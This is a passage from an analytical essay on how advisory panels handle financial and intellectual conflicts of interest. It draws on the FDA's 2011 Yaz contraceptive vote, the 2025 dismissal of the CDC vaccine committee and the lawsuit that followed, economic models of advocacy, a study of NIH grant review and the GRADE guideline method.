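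- Elizabeth Raymond had done a study for Barr, which she submitted for publication in May 2008, a month before Barr signed a licensing agreement with Bayer.

These ties differ widely. Hillard had recently received personal payments related to the pills under review, while Raymond's study had ended before her funder had a stake in them. Washington Monthly found no sign that any of the four had hidden anything from the FDA. The agency had decided that none of the ties was disqualifying and did not mention them at the meeting.

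The result of a recount depends on whom one leaves out. The table assumes that Wolfe would have voted no.

| Change to the vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 |
| Add Wolfe | 15 | 12 |
| Leave out Hillard and add Wolfe | 14 | 12 |
| Leave out all four members with ties | 11 | 11 |
| Leave out all four and add Wolfe | 11 | 12 |

Restoring Wolfe's vote alone would not have changed the outcome. Removing the four would have produced a tie, and making both changes would have produced a majority against the pills. The result therefore depended on eligibility decisions officials made before the meeting. The recount cannot show that money changed anyone's vote, since the four might have voted yes without it.

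If the 15 yes votes had fallen at random among the 26 members, all four people with ties would have voted yes about one time in eleven. That is suggestive but weak evidence, and medical specialty may explain the pattern as well as the money does. National Center for Health Research's *Letter to Dr. Hamburg, FDA Commissioner*, a protest from several women's health advocates, names seven practising gynaecologists who all voted yes, including Hillard. Leaving out those seven and the other three members with ties reduces the vote to 5 yes and 11 no. Johnson and Burke were also professors of gynaecology.

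### A question that members understood differently

Members also explained their votes aloud. Almost all the yes voters had compared the pills with pregnancy, which also causes clots, while the no voters had compared them with other contraceptive pills, which prevent pregnancy just as well. Burke accepted that the pills seemed to carry a moderate extra risk but thought it was still lower than the risk from pregnancy. She also worried that a no vote would sound like a call to take the pills off the market. Sean Hennessy, another yes voter, thought doctors should rarely prescribe them.

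Elaine Morrato voted yes but said she would vote no if the standard were a benefit over other pills. If her vote is counted as a no, the original count becomes 14 to 12, and the recount without the four advisers and with Wolfe becomes 10 to 13.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about which comparison the FDA wanted. The agency could have asked separately whether the pills caused more clots than the alternatives, and what it should do if they did. Regardless of who was allowed to vote, those answers would have been more useful than a 15 to 11 vote on a question that members interpreted in two ways.

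The vote did not bind the agency. In April 2012 the agency warned that drospirenone pills might carry a higher risk of clots than some other birth control pills, but said it could not conclude that they caused the difference. The pills stayed on sale with revised labels. POGO had asked for a new panel, and that September Warner replied that this was "not necessary", according to Gaffney (2012) in *Consumer Advocacy Group Fires Back at FDA Over Transparency of Advisory Committees*.

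### Money and opinions as sources of bias

A financial tie gives someone a reason to prefer an outcome whether or not the evidence supports it. A consultant may hope for more work or feel loyal to a company that has treated them well. An opinion can also distort judgement, because people tend to look harder for flaws in studies that contradict them and dislike admitting a public mistake. But opinions usually reflect evidence too. Someone who has read ten studies and concluded that a drug is dangerous may be stubborn or may be right, and colleagues can examine their reasons.

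An adviser's opinions and financial ties are harder to separate in practice. In a report for women suing Bayer, a former FDA commissioner quoted internal company documents that described Hillard as a "Yasmin advocate". Companies like to hire doctors who already think well of their products, so a paid consultant's favourable vote may reflect an opinion they held before they were hired.

This complicates the studies of how FDA advisers vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the agency's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. In 73% of the meetings, at least one participant had a financial conflict. Of all participants, 28% had a conflict, yet the FDA excluded only about 1% of them. Leaving out the votes of everyone with a conflict would have narrowed the margins but not changed any outcome. Lurie worked for Wolfe's group at Public Citizen, which was known to want stricter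 rules, so the result was inconvenient for the group to publish.

Averages like these can hide close votes, in which a few members can change the result. In February 2005 an FDA panel of 32 considered Vioxx and Bextra, two painkillers linked to heart attacks. It voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17 to 13 that Bextra could stay. Ten members had ties to the manufacturers, and they voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. Without them the votes would have been 14 to 8 against Vioxx and 12 to 8 against Bextra.

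Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied about 1,400 advisers who served between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for the product under review about 52% of the time. The figure was about 63% for members with ties only to the company that made the product, and about 84% for those who sat on that company's advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to several competing companies did not show this tendency to favor the product. This is the best evidence that particular ties matter more than ties in general, but it doesn't show whether the money influenced votes or companies chose to pay advisers who already favored their products.

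Opinions are much harder to study than financial ties because they leave no equivalent of a payment record. So there is fairly good evidence that financial ties predict votes, but the case for excluding people with intellectual conflicts depends mostly on general psychology and on how their presence looks to outsiders.

### What disclosure can fix

The FDA did not tell the public about the four members' ties because federal law, as Warner described it, keeps the forms confidential unless the agency grants a waiver. The public therefore learns about a tie only when officials consider it serious and let the person take part anyway. The share of participants with waivers fell from 15% in 2007 to 1% in 2011. Committee members may have had fewer conflicts, but the drop also means the public heard about fewer ties. POGO wanted the FDA to post every member's form.

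Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. FDA advisers may be better at discounting biased advice than the people in the experiment, because they are experts who can read the studies themselves.

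Well-informed listeners can discount a consultant's arguments, but the consultant's vote still counts as much as anyone else's. Disclosure is therefore a better remedy for what advisers say than for how they vote, so the FDA's second offer to Wolfe, a non-voting seat, had some merit. He could have questioned Bayer's scientists and explained his reasons, and everyone present would have known about the newsletter.

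But the agency applied this remedy only to him. It could have asked Hillard to speak without voting too, since she had been paid to advise the manufacturer on the same kind of pill 14 months earlier. Or it could have let both of them vote and announced the newsletter and the payments at the start. Either rule would have been easier to defend. The agency had used the second one in 2004 for the two task force members at the antidepressant meeting.

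### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends, at no cost to the patient.

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he became health secretary. When he dismissed the members in June 2025, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the committee was plagued by persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only removing every member would restore public trust. His department added that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028, a reason that has more to do with control of the committee than with bias.

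Critics answered that, under the committee's existing rules, members already declared their interests and abstained from voting on products they had ties to. Pham-Kanter, by then publishing as Genevieve Kanter, found with colleagues that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. If those figures are right, the complaint fit the committee of 2000 much better than the one Kennedy dismissed. Even if a few members had serious conflicts, that would have been a reason to remove those members, not all 17.

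Some of Kennedy's defenders made a different argument, accusing the old members of an intellectual conflict. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has brought many cases over vaccines, claimed in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that they were almost entirely focused on promoting vaccines and paid little attention to safety. He offered no count of votes or statements to support this. One would also expect a record of recommending vaccines from a committee that reviews products after the FDA has found them safe and effective.

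### The replacements and their votes

Several of the new members had taken strong public positions. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had called in 2023 for an immediate stop to mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which he said were causing deaths among young people. Robert Malone was a prominent critic of the same vaccines. He and Martin Kulldorff, the new committee's first chair, had also been expert witnesses for people suing the vaccine maker Merck. Other appointees were more conventional, and Siri complained that some of them promoted vaccines as blindly as the old members had.

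Levi later led the committee's working group on COVID-19 vaccines. Under the standard the FDA applied to Wolfe, he would have lost his vote on them, because "stop giving them" is at least as firm a recommendation as "do not use". The expert witnesses had a financial tie as well as a public commitment to one side, because they were paid for their work in lawsuits. The department had therefore not adopted a general rule against people with settled views, though none of this shows that any of them was wrong about vaccines.

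The committee also changed how it heard evidence. CDC scientists and working groups had usually reviewed a question for months before a vote. At the new panel's first meeting, in June 2025, Lyn Redwood, a former president of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, gave the presentation on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in a small share of flu vaccines. CDC staff had written a review that found no link between thimerosal and developmental disorders, but it disappeared from the committee's website before the meeting. On the day of Redwood's presentation, members voted to recommend only flu vaccines without the preservative.

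In September the panel advised against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four and postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. Siri spoke at length about the childhood vaccine schedule at the same meeting.

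Letting an advocate address a committee is reasonable, and the FDA had offered Wolfe the same chance. Siri had no vote, and members could question him. The thimerosal session was worse because the committee heard one side's case without the staff review that contradicted it. An advocate's presentation is most useful when someone who knows the evidence equally well is there to answer it.

### The lawsuit and the frozen committee

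The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) quotes Murphy's description of some appointees as "distinctly unqualified". He blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the new panel's votes, including the one on hepatitis B. He also blocked a January CDC decision to cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children.

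The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the ruling left the committee unable to work, because opponents would challenge any new appointments too. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health. Some of the appeal judges were sceptical of Murphy's order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees.

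*ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone, 2026), written by two of Kennedy's supporters, cites as a precedent the Biden administration's removal of all the members of two Environmental Protection Agency scientific committees in 2021. Some of the dismissed advisers sued, claiming that the new committees were unbalanced, and lost. Robert Malone, a co-author, was among Kennedy's appointees, but the example is fair and shows that replacing a whole committee isn't unlawful in itself. It is less relevant to the appointees' qualifications, which Murphy's ruling addressed separately. Siri, who also opposed the ruling, complained that government lawyers had not even given the judge the appointees' CVs.

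By November 2026 the committee had not met for almost a year. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026), from a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy, lists three cancelled meetings and gives February 2027 as the date of the next one. The CDC had asked for nominations at the end of October, but Kennedy had not seated any replacements.

The gap has already affected patients. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that Medicare covers it for older people under a separate law. But private insurers don't have to cover it without a committee vote, so some people aged 50 to 64 have paid for it themselves.

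### Who decides which views count as bias

FDA officials made the decision in 2011. Woodcock's drug centre regulated the pills and would receive the committee's advice, so she had an interest in how the meeting went. In 2025 the decision was made by Kennedy, the health secretary, who had spent years arguing about vaccines. There is no evidence that Woodcock wanted a particular result, and Kennedy had legal authority over appointments. Still, both were judging the impartiality of people who might disagree with them.

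A judge is more independent but knows less about the subject. Levi did not see how Murphy was qualified to assess the members' expertise, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* (2026) in The Defender, a news outlet run by Children's Health Defense. A court can check whether a secretary followed the required procedure and whether an appointee has any record of work on vaccines. It is less able to judge whether a statistician's views on vaccine safety are a reasonable minority position or a disqualifying error.

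Officials can reduce these problems by writing the rule before they know whom it will affect. It might bar people from voting if a company with a stake in the outcome pays them, or if they are a party or paid witness in a related dispute. People who have only published an opinion could vote after disclosing it. Under that rule, Wolfe would have kept his vote on Yaz, and Levi would have kept his on COVID-19 vaccines unless he had some other conflict. Anyone who accepts one of these results but objects to the other is probably objecting to the opinion itself.

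A conflict rule can't settle whether an appointee knows enough to judge the evidence, or whether the committee as a whole is balanced. Wolfe thought that members' expert conclusions did not make a committee unbalanced under the Act. Siri praised the new vaccine panel as a move "toward balance", while Murphy found that the same panel lacked it. They could disagree because "balanced" might mean that a committee reflects the range of views among vaccine researchers, or the range among the public. The two meanings would produce very different committees, so a secretary who can choose between them has a lot of power over the advice.

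## What excluding informed reviewers costs, in theory and at the NIH

Officials who remove an adviser for having a conclusion usually cite the appearance of impartiality as the benefit, but they seldom estimate what they lose. A small invented example illustrates this loss, and a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) measured something similar in practice.

### Five analysts and one drug

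Suppose a drug is either harmful or safe, and the two are equally likely before anyone looks. Five analysts study it independently. Each sees one of three kinds of evidence, with these probabilities:

| Evidence | If the drug is harmful | If the drug is safe | Likelihood ratio for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ambiguous | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Points to safety | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/5 |

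A single analyst who guesses when the evidence is ambiguous is right 70% of the time. Five analysts who follow the balance of their combined evidence, and toss a coin when it is even, are right about 90% of the time.

Now suppose the agency excludes everyone who has reached a conclusion. On average, three of the five members leave. The rest saw ambiguous evidence, which is equally common with harmful and safe drugs, so they can only guess, and the panel is right half the time.

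Two assumptions make exclusion look more harmful in this example. The first is that the analysts' evidence is independent. If all five had read the same studies in the same way, the full panel would be no better than a single analyst, and exclusion would lower its accuracy from 70% to 50%. The second is that excluding the analysts also removes their evidence. If they could first explain what they saw to five newcomers who believed them, the newcomers would also be right 90% of the time. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing what the analysts know, and an agency can take away their votes without losing that knowledge.

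### What if some of them are campaigning?

The usual worry about people who have reached a conclusion is that some would say the same thing whatever evidence they saw. Suppose each analyst has a 50% chance of being a campaigner who always says "harmful", and the forum can't tell who the campaigners are.

If the drug is harmful, an analyst chosen at random reports "harmful" with probability 0.75 (all of the campaigners and half of the rest). If the drug is safe, the probability of a "harmful" report is 0.55. The likelihood ratio of a "harmful" report therefore falls from 5 to about 1.4, so five such reports together are slightly weaker evidence than one from an analyst known to be honest. A "safe" report is still as informative as before, because no campaigner would make it.

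A forum that understands this should call the drug safe if even one analyst does, and it will be right about 77% of the time. Identifying the campaigners and ignoring them would raise its accuracy only to 79%. Discounting is therefore much better than excluding everyone with a conclusion, and nearly as good as excluding only the campaigners, which no agency can do reliably.

| Arrangement | Right if harmful | Right if safe | Right overall |
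|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest analysts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone with a conclusion excluded | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half campaign, forum discounts | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Half campaign, forum believes everyone | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| Honest, but those who conclude "harmful" excluded | 30% | 98% | 64% |

A forum that can't discount reports, and so takes each one at face value, does worse. It still beats a coin toss overall, but it warns against 78% of safe drugs. If a needless warning is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed harm, the forum would do better to hear nobody and issue no warnings.

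In the last row of the table, the analysts are honest again, but the agency removes only those who conclude that the drug is harmful. The remaining analysts either have no view or think the drug is safe. The panel can then call a drug harmful only by tossing a coin when nobody has a view, so it passes 70% of harmful drugs. If it treats a lack of complaints as clearance, it passes all of them. The overall score of 64% is higher than the score for excluding everyone, but only because the panel is nearly always right about safe drugs.

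The removals of Mosholder and Wolfe resembled this last arrangement more than a general rule, since people with more favourable views of the drugs took part in both meetings. If a forum knows why each seat is empty, it can count the empty seat as a report of harm, which brings the panel back to 90%. But an agency that removes an adviser to avoid controversy has little wish to publicise the reason.

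### Paying people to take sides

Unlike the analysts discussed so far, real evaluators have to look for their evidence, and what they expect to happen afterwards affects how hard they look.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave the standard economic argument for having people argue opposite sides. In its model, a decision-maker can keep things as they are or move in either of two opposite directions, as a drug agency might leave a label alone, tighten it or relax it. Someone has to search separately for evidence on each side. The decision-maker can't observe how hard they search and can only make their pay depend on the final decision.

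In a simplified version, each search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. If one investigator does both searches, the agency has to pay a bonus when the label changes, because a bonus for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. But if the investigator finds evidence on both sides, the evidence cancels out, the label stays the same, and the investigator gets nothing.

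An investigator who searches one side has a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises this only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because success in the second search can cancel success in the first. The second search takes 1 unit of effort, so the bonus has to be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make the gain of 12 percentage points worthwhile. The agency then expects to pay 3.5 for 2 units of effort.

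With two advocates, one gets a bonus if the label becomes stricter and the other if it becomes looser. Each has a 21% chance of earning the bonus, which requires finding something when the opponent doesn't. A bonus of about 4.8 is enough to make each of them search, and the agency expects to pay each of them 1, or 2 in all. If each search has a 50% chance or more of finding something, the single investigator won't do both searches for any bonus, because the second no longer improves the odds of earning it.

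The single investigator also has a reason to be dishonest after finding evidence on both sides, because hiding the evidence for one side earns the bonus. An advocate will hide unwelcome evidence too, but the opposing advocate is paid to find it.

This is a good argument for hearing two committed sides, but it depends on how people are paid. An FDA reviewer earns the same salary whatever happens to the label, so the problem that advocates solve is less severe there. It may not disappear, because an analyst who finds a danger gets more attention than one who finds balanced evidence. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, allows pay to depend on the information supplied as well as the decision, and still concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

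The other requirement is that both advocates have enough money and access to do their search. This is harder to meet at a safety hearing, where a manufacturer has its own trial data and a staff to analyse them, while the person arguing for a warning may have only the published papers.

### An adviser who disagrees

People can also disagree when no bonus is involved. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who both want a decision that fits the facts but start with different beliefs about what the facts are. Each knows what the other believes. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence and bears the cost. The adviser can hide a result but can't falsify it.

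Suppose a forum expects a drug to harm 10 patients in 10,000, while its adviser expects 14. Both would give a new study as much weight as their existing beliefs, so each would move halfway from their own estimate to the study's result. The adviser expects the study to show 14, which would move the forum to 12 and leave the adviser at 14, so the adviser expects the gap between them to shrink from 4 to 2.

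In Che and Kartik's model, the loss from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. The adviser therefore expects the study to reduce the loss caused by this disagreement from 16 to 4, a gain of 12. An adviser whose initial estimate was 12 would expect a gain of only 3. One who agreed with the forum from the start would have nobody to persuade and would investigate only to improve the decision. Advisers who disagree more with the forum therefore investigate more.

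It also gives the adviser a reason to hide results. Suppose the study shows 8. Reporting it would move the forum to 9, but the adviser now thinks the true number is 11, so silence, which leaves the forum at 10, keeps it closer to the adviser's estimate. If the study shows zero, reporting it would move the forum to 5. The adviser's own estimate is now 7, which is closer to 5 than to 10, so the adviser reports the result. If silence leaves the forum where it was, the adviser hides moderately unwelcome results, those between 2 and 10, but reveals very unwelcome ones because the adviser finds them convincing too.

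When the adviser reports no result, a sensible forum will suspect that one is being hidden and lower its estimate below 10. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, though it is rational. It is unfair to an adviser who really found nothing, and it gives every dissenting adviser another reason to work until they have a result to show.

The balance between these effects depends on whether the amount of evidence is fixed. If it is, Che and Kartik find that the best adviser agrees with the decision-maker and so hides nothing. If the adviser's effort can produce more evidence, a slight disagreement is better than none, because the extra effort outweighs the small amount of hiding. They show that a large disagreement is better still only when the results are public. Even then, listeners can discourage an adviser with extreme views from trying if they ignore surprising evidence or take it as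 a sign that the adviser is incompetent.

An agency could use this by requiring evaluators to register each analysis before running it and to hand over every result. A dissenter would still have a reason to investigate but much less opportunity to hide findings.

### Opinions, stakes and who decides

The same model gives a reason to treat opinions and financial ties differently, which the voting records of FDA advisers could not provide. A person who prefers a particular outcome, whatever the facts, has no reason to expect the evidence to support it. The preference therefore adds no motive to investigate when the results will be public, and when they are private, the person hides unwelcome results just as someone with a different opinion would. Che and Kartik conclude that a small difference in preferences, unlike a small difference of opinion, does not reliably benefit the decision-maker.

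Someone who wants an outcome and expects the evidence to support it, whom Che and Kartik call a "zealot", investigates harder than a "skeptic", who wants the outcome but doubts that the evidence will support it. For example, a company scientist who wants a drug to succeed but suspects that it is dangerous may prefer not to run the decisive study at all.

Giving the adviser the final decision makes things worse in this model, because an adviser who can act on their own opinion doesn't need to persuade anyone and so searches less for evidence. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should keep the authority and choose an adviser with a slightly different view. This fits an arrangement in which an evaluator argues before the forum but does not vote, like the seat the FDA offered Wolfe.

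These results assume the decision can be any number, but many safety panels vote yes or no. Che and Kartik acknowledge other models in which this difference matters. Dur and Swank (2005) found that with a yes-or-no choice, an undecided decision-maker does best with an undecided adviser. Gerardi and Yariv (2007) studied juries and found that the best juror is often strongly biased against the decision-maker's position, since new evidence can only help that juror. So economic theory does not give a single answer about whom to invite.

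There is little evidence that real people behave this way. Che and Kartik report that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent, as one would expect if disagreement makes judges work harder to persuade. But judges also disagree more about difficult cases, which take more pages to explain.

### Conclusions written before the evidence

The campaigners in the first example resemble the "clever arguer" in *The Bottom Line* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. In the essay, one of two boxes contains a diamond. The owner of box B pays the clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B therefore contains the diamond, then fills the space above with supporting arguments. A "curious inquirer" examines the boxes first and writes the conclusion last.

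Their pages might look alike, but the arguer would have written the same last line wherever the diamond was. That line therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about where the diamond is, and arguments added afterwards can't change that.

This supports excluding people only if they fixed their conclusion before looking at the data. An evaluator may have reached a conclusion before the committee meets but after months with the data, as Mosholder did, so officials are wrong to treat every early conclusion as prejudgement. A contributor to the discussion of *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, suggests a better test, which is to judge the quality of the method that produced the conclusion. A committee could ask an evaluator which results would have changed their mind, and whether they chose their method before they saw the numbers.

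In a comment under his own essay, Yudkowsky said he had meant it as advice on judging one's own conclusions, and warned readers against using it to dismiss other people's arguments. Someone paid to argue can also accuse an opponent of only arguing cleverly. A reader replied that it still matters whether the speaker is an inquirer or an arguer, since the inquirer's conclusion is more likely to be true. Both are right, because the arguer's conclusion deserves no weight, but the argument may contain a fact that anyone can check.

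Checking the facts is not enough when someone has selected them. Yudkowsky argues in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) that listeners should also consider what a selective speaker left out. In the drug example, suppose an advocate has read six independent studies, each as informative as one analyst's evidence, and mentions two that point to harm. Taken alone, the two have a combined likelihood ratio of 25, which would raise a 50% probability of harm to 96%.

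But if the advocate would have mentioned every study that pointed to harm, then the other four studies did not point to harm. Each such result is a little over half as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe (0.5 against 0.9). Including all four reduces the ratio from 25 to about 2.4, and the probability that the drug is harmful to 70%. The committee can make this correction only if it knows there were six studies, so a full list of the studies may protect it more than banning the advocate would.

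Yudkowsky is just as suspicious of people who refuse to take a side. In *Pretending to be Wise* (2009) he criticises adults who break up a playground fight by announcing that they don't care who started it. They look mature and fair, but they treat the bully the same as the victim. A neutral verdict can be wrong like any other. Yudkowsky accepts that someone may judge the two sides equal, or have better things to do than investigate, but he objects to treating either as a sign of superior wisdom.

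The criticism applies to an evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that a drug is harmful but tells the committee that "the evidence is mixed". That evaluator is withholding information, just as an advocate does by leaving out four studies. The criticism does not apply to an evaluator who gives the 80% estimate and the reasons for it but declines to say what the agency should do, or to a chair who keeps quiet until both sides have spoken.

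### Grant reviewers who know the field

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li measured what informed but biased reviewers contribute at the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the NIH's grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same subject as an applicant can judge the proposal better, but may also want more money to go to that subject.

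An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the data in detail. Li assembled almost 100,000 applications for the R01, the main grant for university biomedical laboratories, from more than 2,000 committee meetings between 1992 and 2005. About a quarter of the applications won funding. She counted a reviewer as linked to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

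Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. R01 applicants usually have to show substantial results before they apply, and they often publish that work even if the NIH turns them down. She therefore searched for papers that each applicant published on the proposal's subject within a year of the review, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. Most of this research was under way before any grant money could have paid for it. She also compared applications with similar scores but different funding outcomes, and found no sign that winning a grant raised her measure of quality.

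Bias and expertise should affect funding in different ways. These invented funding rates show how:

| Committee | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No linked reviewer | 20% | 30% |
| Linked reviewer with bias only | 25% | 35% |
| Linked reviewer with expertise only | 15% | 35% |
| Linked reviewer with both | 20% | 40% |

Li's regression separately estimates the effects of reviewers' bias, which raises the chances of weak and strong applications alike, and their expertise, which widens the gap between those chances. One term is for being linked to a reviewer, and the other is for how much more closely funding follows quality when there is a link.

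A simple comparison could still mislead, because better scientists are cited by more people, including reviewers, and citation counts measure quality imperfectly. Li therefore used a difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence, but the two groups have similar scientific records. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had links to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones. Any advantage from being linked to a permanent member instead of a temporary one should then reflect the member's influence on the committee more than the applicant's merit.

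She found both effects. In the draft, each additional linked permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member was linked to the applicant, by more than 50% in the draft.

The net benefit of the linked reviewers was small. Li estimated that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article. The draft gave 2% to 3%. The article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so the study is better evidence that a ban would not help than that it would do great harm.

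### How far to trust the estimate

If scientists cite established colleagues partly because they are established, Li's measure of quality will make a committee that favours the same people seem to have chosen well. Li recognised that this would lead her to underestimate bias. In that case the 3% might be too high, and the true effect of a ban could be close to zero or even positive.

Comparing citations across submitted applications also can't show who never applied, or who put in less effort because they expected bias. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, an account of Li's working paper, Love writes that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field or institution may put less effort into her research and her application. Li told the American Economic Association that students from minority groups or rural colleges may likewise decide against a career in science if the field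 looks like a club.

Closeness does not always produce favouritism, either. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Perhaps experts see more flaws in work they understand, or dislike competition. A forum that wants to discount an insider's opinion therefore needs evidence about which way that particular group of evaluators leans.

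### From grants to safety panels

The fall of 3% is much smaller than the fall from 90% to 50% in the example, probably mainly because an NIH committee without its linked reviewers would still consist of biomedical scientists who can read a proposal, while the undecided analysts in the example know nothing. Most safety panels lie in between. When there are ten published studies, as there were for the contraceptives Wolfe had warned about, other members can read them. But when one analyst has spent months combining unpublished trials, or a single outside team has tested an AI model, perhaps nobody else knows what they learned.

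Li's reviewers also differ from the advisers in the FDA disputes, because citing someone's work is a much weaker commitment than telling the public not to take a drug. Her study supports keeping people who are close to a subject, but it is weaker evidence about people who have publicly committed themselves to an answer. The 3% is an average over thousands of grants, where a mistake usually means that a good project loses to a slightly worse one. A safety panel makes fewer decisions, and one bad decision can injure many people, so a modest improvement in judgement or a modest reduction in bias may be worth more there.

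The draft includes a model that suggests when an expert is too biased for their advice to be useful. In the model, a reviewer sends the committee a message that nobody can check. If the bias is small, the committee does better by listening, even though it will fund a few undeserving projects. Beyond a certain level of bias, the committee ignores the advice and loses the reviewer's knowledge, even though the reviewer still takes part. Safety evaluators can avoid this by giving the body they advise findings it can check along with their opinion. A reputation for exaggeration hurts them most when they can offer only an opinion.

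The NIH study can't show whether an agency should let informed people speak but not vote, because linked reviewers did both. Li had only each committee's final scores, since the NIH destroyed individual scores after the meeting. A safety agency could learn more by asking panel members for probability estimates about a drug before and after an evaluator speaks, and keeping those estimates. Once the truth about the drug became clearer, the agency could check whether evaluators with strong opinions had made the others' estimates more or less accurate.

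## How medical guidelines separate evidence from recommendations

Medicine has more experience than the NIH of having different people advise and decide. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations to doctors, usually written by a panel appointed by a medical society or government body. Many panels now rate the evidence before deciding what to recommend, and some organisations give the two tasks to different people.

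The most widely used method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. The international GRADE Working Group maintains it and publishes the official description, the *GRADE Book*. In 2025 the BMJ published a simpler version, Core GRADE, in seven articles.

### From a question to a level of certainty

A panel starts with a question that names a population, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes, as Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain in the first of those articles. For example, a panel might ask whether people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, do better on the blood thinner warfarin or on aspirin. The panel then rates each outcome as critical, important or unimportant, and ignores the unimportant ones. In this example, it would consider strokes, serious bleeding and the burden of regular blood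 tests.

Reviewers next search for all relevant studies and estimate the effect on each outcome. They report absolute as well as relative effects, because halving the risk of stroke prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients if the risk was 2% but only one if it was 0.2%.

They then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. In Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, randomised trials start at high, while other studies start at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

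- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, such as doctors who knew which patients took the drug.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies looked at different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few patients to give a narrow estimate.
- **Publication bias:** unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished.

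They can raise the rating of non-randomised studies if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

On this scale, the randomised trials that Mosholder combined would have started with a rating of high. The doubts about classification would have lowered that rating by a level or two, and the Columbia review would have reversed most of that reduction.

The overall rating is the lowest one given to any critical outcome, so a drug with well-studied benefits and poorly studied harms gets a low rating overall.

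### From certainty to a recommendation

The panel records its next set of judgements in an evidence-to-decision table. In *What is GRADE?*, the GRADE Working Group asks guideline developers to describe the size and balance of the good and bad effects, the value of each outcome and the certainty of the evidence. Panels can add cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. In *Evidence to Decision*, Australia's medical research council (NHMRC) advises panels to publish these judgements next to each recommendation.

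A recommendation is for or against a treatment, and is either strong or conditional (called "weak" in older guidelines). A strong recommendation means that all or almost all well-informed patients should get the same advice, so a doctor can follow it without a long discussion. A conditional recommendation suits most patients but not all, so the doctor should find out what the patient wants.

Neumann (2014) uses warfarin as an example in the doctoral thesis *Clinical Practice Guidelines*. The numbers below are for 1,000 patients treated for a year. The fourth column multiplies the number of strokes by three because patients consider a stroke about three times as bad as a serious bleed, according to the best available estimate.

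| Patient's risk of stroke | Strokes prevented | Extra bleeds | Strokes prevented × 3 | Recommendation on warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 8 | 120 | Strong, for |
| Moderate | 9 | 8 | 27 | Conditional, for |
| Low | 5 | 8 | 15 | Conditional, against |

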